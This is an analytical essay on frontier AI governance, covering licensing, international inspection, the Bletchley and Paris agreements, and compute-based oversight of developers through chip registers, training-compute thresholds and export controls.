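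A company can weaken its safety policy as quickly as it can improve it, and some precautions are too expensive for one company to take alone. Belfield thought developers were unlikely to adopt security strong enough to keep out a hostile state unless governments required it of their competitors too. A law can address most of these problems by requiring developers to test and report while leaving the details to a regulator.

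Licences may also entrench large firms, which, unlike newcomers, can afford compliance staff and have the expertise to help write the standards. Belfield answers that a high threshold would affect only the few companies that can afford to train frontier models, and that compliance would cost them a small fraction of their budgets. This is a fair defence of licensing as long as the threshold stays high, but not of his allied project, which he estimates might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. He accepts that this would concentrate power further, and wants Congress and the courts to oversee the project.

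Another complaint is that concern about extreme risks draws attention away from people AI already harms, for example through biased decisions or surveillance. Regulators have limited staff, and those testing whether a model could help make a weapon have less time to investigate why another model rejects job applicants. Kemp and colleagues replied in 2019 that governments should deal with both kinds of problem together, because how they handle present problems shapes what they can do later. The 2021 mechanisms suit this approach well, since an audit or a bounty can uncover bias as easily as a safety flaw.

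The programme's later work fits it less well. AI:FAR now concentrates on the most powerful systems, and Belfield's plan is mostly about threats to national security, though he says this does not mean other AI matters less. The critics have a reasonable objection to these priorities, even if the same tools would serve both purposes.

### Would great powers accept inspection?

The sceptics can make a good case from history. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for much of the Cold War. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than it looks, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, while an AI regime would need to cover the states that already have the most powerful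 systems.

Trager and colleagues try to avoid the problem by leaving inspection to each country's own regulator. That makes the scheme easier to accept, but a government could be lenient with a favoured company, and the international body might not find out. Some secrets might also leak through the standards. For example, a rule based on how much computing power a dangerous model needs must change when someone finds a more efficient way to train one, and the country that made the discovery may not want to reveal it. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's methods for handling intelligence, such as private briefings to a few trusted staff, but they do not expect these to solve the problem completely.

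Belfield would begin with remote checks that do not reveal what a data centre is working on, and add inspections later. He points out that the IAEA did not agree its model for inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. This is a reasonable answer to people who say that inspection can never happen, but inspections that took as long to agree could come too late if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

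### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones for their proposed regime and settle its structure within six months. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The US and China both signed its declaration, but no such regime followed. According to CSER, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote an article about the summit and the next steps he hoped for on regulation and international collaboration.

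Belfield later judged the summits favourably. He thought they gave governments shared evidence about the risks and a place to bring their rules closer together, and he valued China's participation. At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on how they would respond as their models became more dangerous. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has published such a policy and kept to it. But Belfield also counted the US among the governments that had adopted frontier regulation, largely because of an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

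The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, shows what companies will now agree to without a law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The text also provides for alerts about serious incidents and for outside testing "where appropriate". Two ideas from the 2021 paper have therefore reached a document signed by leading developers. However, the words "where appropriate" weaken the promise of testing considerably, because they leave room to argue about when outsiders may test. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak.

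The list of signatories is a bigger weakness. Ten companies and six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed at first, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did Britain, the host at Bletchley. Belfield says five places dominate the supply of advanced chips (the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), and only the Netherlands signed. The signatories therefore could not enforce the Call by withholding chips on their own. The list remains open, so this could change.

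Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Part of what the 2019 proposal asked for now exists. In 2025, UN members launched a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, 2025). Guterres put forward 40 experts for the panel, who serve in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives (Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*). Neither body is an inspectorate, and there is no evidence that the Cambridge and Oxford advice led to either.

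A year may be enough. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the convention that set up the aviation organisation in about a month. But the great powers broadly wanted the same thing from aviation, and Trager and colleagues doubt that this is true of AI. In Shenzhen, four days before Guterres spoke, Trump had also opposed global rules. If countries agree on a framework by November 2027, it will probably either leave out the US or give overseers very little power.

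## Whether governing computing power can govern AI

The developers covered by an AI agreement are hard to find because software is easy to copy and hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments could look for the chips instead. The paper set out options without endorsing them all, and its nineteen co-authors disagreed about which were desirable. Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and Belfield of CFI led the work. Their co-authors included Avin, Coyle and the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller, who were also at Cambridge.

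### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Frontier developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is the easiest of these to govern:

- Governments can detect it. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a type widely used for training, draws more than 25 megawatts, and a large data centre can cost billions of dollars.
- Owners can exclude people from it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, but nobody can take back a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed.
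- Regulators can measure it, because chips have a known speed and memory and can be counted.
- Very few companies make it. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

Detection is limited because a satellite image may show a data centre but not what its chips are doing, and a determined state could build one underground.

Governments usually regulate a product when companies sell it or people use it. Sastry and colleagues think that would be too late for the most dangerous models, because a thief needs relatively few chips to run a stolen copy. Training takes thousands of chips at once, so it is easier to monitor.

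### Twelve ways to use compute

The paper groups its ideas under three capacities. Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI, allocation means influencing who gets compute, and enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. Some of the mechanisms already exist, while others need basic research.

| Capacity | Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Estimate developers' abilities from public information about their compute | Possible now, but imprecise |
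| Visibility | Make developers and cloud companies report large training runs | In force in the US in 2024, since revoked |
| Visibility | Keep an international register of AI chips | Needs a cheap, tamper-resistant identifier |
| Visibility | Check what chips are doing without exposing private data | Needs research, though cloud companies already have billing records |
| Allocation | Direct compute to beneficial research | Governments already subsidise some access |
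| Allocation | Shift compute between or within countries | Export controls exist; new capacity in poorer countries would take years |
| Allocation | Change the pace of AI progress | Chip subsidies exist; quotas and reserves are only ideas |
| Allocation | Build a joint "CERN for AI" | No agreement on who would control it |
| Enforcement | Limit how many chips a user can link together | Speculative |
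| Enforcement | Restrict or disable chips remotely | Speculative, though the cryptography exists |
| Enforcement | Require several parties to approve a risky training run | Speculative, and only for extreme risks |
| Enforcement | Have cloud companies cut off customers who break the rules | Needs new rules more than new technology |

The chip register is an example of visibility. Manufacturers would give each chip an identity, and sellers would report every transfer. If the register showed 5,000 chips at a company in Malaysia and an inspector found only 3,000, investigators would know who last declared the missing chips. According to the paper, there is little danger of a secret factory making unregistered chips, because advanced chips are so hard to manufacture.

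One or more governments could change the pace of AI progress by setting up a compute reserve, which would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and control their release. In the paper's example, the reserve reviews AI progress every six months, decides that society cannot keep up, and fills only half of each order. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers some evidence that this would work. In its model of AI progress, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task AI can complete. But the reserve would raise chip prices, and its managers would have enormous power over the industry.

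A regulator could enforce rules remotely through a digital licence on each chip, which it would renew periodically. If the owner used the chip for a forbidden training run, the licence would lapse and the chip would slow down or stop. A government could then let hospitals in a rival country buy chips without letting laboratories there train frontier models. However, a hacker who gained control of the system could shut down a data centre.

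### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment. Both need a scarce physical input, expensive facilities and a long process that inspectors can monitor. States have tracked nuclear material for decades with serial numbers, inspections and export controls, and no terrorist has used a nuclear weapon. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the goods that the main nuclear suppliers' group controls has at least six manufacturers.

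The comparison is weaker at the border, because chips are not radioactive and port detectors cannot find them. It fails more seriously after training, because someone who steals a trained model has the finished product, while someone who steals a bomb design still needs the uranium. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), so one would fit on a portable drive. Compute controls therefore depend on developers keeping their models secure.

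The comparison between chips and uranium also becomes weaker each year, because better engineering quickly reduces the compute needed for a given AI capability but does not much reduce the uranium needed for a bomb.

### How long a threshold lasts

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) multiplied by each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. For a model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ tokens:

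6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 chips need 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. By the paper's power figures, they would draw nearly 40 megawatts throughout. A developer would struggle to hide that from a government with satellites and access to electricity records.

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third each year. The run would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP after about two months. After two years it would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 3,300 chips could finish it in the same 116 days.

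The newest estimate is a little slower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates into an improvement of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. At 2.5 times a year, the run would need 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years. But this figure mainly reflects the cost of running models. For training, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, is tenfold a year, and he thinks anything from twofold to fiftyfold is plausible. After two years of tenfold progress, the run would need 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes 300 chips, and fiftyfold progress would reduce that to a dozen.

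These estimates may exaggerate what someone with a small, hidden cluster could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more when developers use more compute. But Ho thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, including text that stronger models produce, and a small developer can benefit from that too.

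Meanwhile, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a fixed threshold still catches the leading developers. But it no longer catches every model with the capability that worried regulators when they set it. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and want society to use the delay before that capability spreads to build defences, such as better cybersecurity, using the most powerful chips.

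Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for governments to be able to halt AI development. He doubts that a delay would be enough, because one consumer chip might eventually be able to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require restrictions on AI research. Governments might have to track researchers and interview them about their work, which would mean controlling ideas, as compute governance was supposed to avoid doing.

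### Compute thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about training runs using more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because narrow models can be dangerous with much less compute. Both thresholds ended because Trump revoked the order, not because anyone had shown that compute was the wrong thing to measure.

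The EU put its threshold in legislation, the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold will go out of date, so it is sensible that the European Commission can adjust it and can also designate models below it.

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and California's sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in July 2026 the White House was close to finishing a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models, but that it was still unclear which models would qualify.

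The latest argument is over a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, which sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he later put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

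Sacks has a point about start-ups, but a higher threshold could miss dangerous models. No single threshold can work for long, because regulators must lower it as methods improve to keep catching the same dangerous capability, but raise it as the frontier advances to cover only the richest companies. A better law might use compute to decide which models to examine, and then base the heavier duties on what tests show those models can do.

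### When the compute goes into running models

Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to ability. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Ranking models by training compute alone would make GPT-4.5 look more worrying than GPT-5.

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work for longer, which uses more compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested this on seven benchmarks and found that the extra compute helped considerably in advanced mathematics and cybersecurity, but much less in health and software engineering. The cybersecurity result is awkward for regulators because a model that passed its safety tests with little compute could be more dangerous when someone runs it with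 more.

Compute still matters, because running a model for long periods or in thousands of copies also takes many chips. Regulators would need to watch how companies use their data centres after training, but they would miss small uses. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

### Privacy and power

Reports of large training runs could expose trade secrets, and a regulator's database would be an obvious target for spies. The paper also acknowledges that control over compute could help an authoritarian government or let powerful companies influence the rules. It cites Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, two critics of AI licensing, on these dangers. Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails:

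- Leave small-scale AI computing and non-AI chips alone. Data-centre AI chips were only about one in 400,000 of all the chips made in 2022.
- Use technology that protects privacy. Ideally, a regulator would learn only whether a computation had followed the rules.
- Impose controls in advance only where the harm could be too great for anyone to compensate for later.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
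- Limit regulators' powers in law, with protection for whistle-blowers and a right to go to court.

The guardrails answer the privacy objection fairly well. In 2024, reaching the 10²⁶ threshold would have cost a customer about $100 million in cloud computing, so identity checks at that level would not affect ordinary people. But the exemption for small-scale computing will become harder to defend if small clusters can train dangerous models. Governments would then have to leave those clusters unmonitored or start monitoring many more people.

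Concentration of power is harder to prevent. Courts and whistle-blowers can restrain a regulator that collects reports, but they would be a weak check on one that could decide how fast a whole technology advances. The case for reporting rules is therefore much stronger than the case for a compute reserve or a remote off-switch.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Export controls are the most ambitious use of compute governance so far. Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and buyers have looked for ways around the rules. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips illegally. At around $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, far too few for the 30,000-chip run. But if efficiency improves threefold a year, that number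 would be more than enough to repeat the run two years later.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad without importing any. The US closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that chips would be diverted from there. Sales to many American buyers are exempt from this requirement.

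The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, they would take more than twelve years to complete the original training run, but less than seven weeks after two years of tenfold annual improvements. The rule counts data centres that share work as one, which makes it harder to evade by splitting a job between sites.

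The rule supports the paper's claim that governments can exclude people from compute, even when the chips are in another country. It also shows how much effort excluding them takes. The US began by controlling shipments to one rival and now has to know who is using data centres around the world.

### Do chip controls help or harm cooperation?

Supporters say the controls provide time and leverage. Smuggling and renting are indirect evidence that the controls gain time, since Chinese companies would have little reason to do either if they could easily get equivalent chips at home, but they do not show how much. The controls give leverage because a state that wants chips has a reason to accept inspections in return. Belfield's proposed treaty and the plan to certify states both depend on this.

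The opposing argument is that the controls make inspections harder. Two countries that agree to limit AI training must each be confident that the other has declared its chips, and China has little reason to reveal chips that it obtained in breach of American rules. The controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. If it succeeds, the US will lose its leverage, and inspectors will no longer be able to rely on a few companies' sales records. Sastry and colleagues note that China was seeking independence well before the controls of 2022, though the controls may have made this goal more urgent.

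Technical verification will not remove the need for trust. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log how they use every hour of chip time, so that auditors can check whether they have slowed their research. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat, but an audit of declared chips would not cover hidden ones. Controls built into the chips also require trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that they existed, but a remote off-switch would confirm the regulator's suspicions.

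November 2026 provided a partial test. According to BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, the remote-access rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and the US Treasury, which was also preparing the safety dialogue, had helped to write it. The talks still went ahead, so chip controls are compatible with a channel for reporting incidents, but that channel does not require either country to count the other's chips.

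Whether the controls give the US leverage over safety depends on what China could do to get them relaxed. The new rule applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, not on how they train their models or whether they admit inspectors. It may gain time, but it gives a Chinese developer no reason to accept inspection. Offering more chips in exchange for verified limits on training would provide a reason, but the US would then have to give a rival some of the compute it has spent four years trying to withhold.
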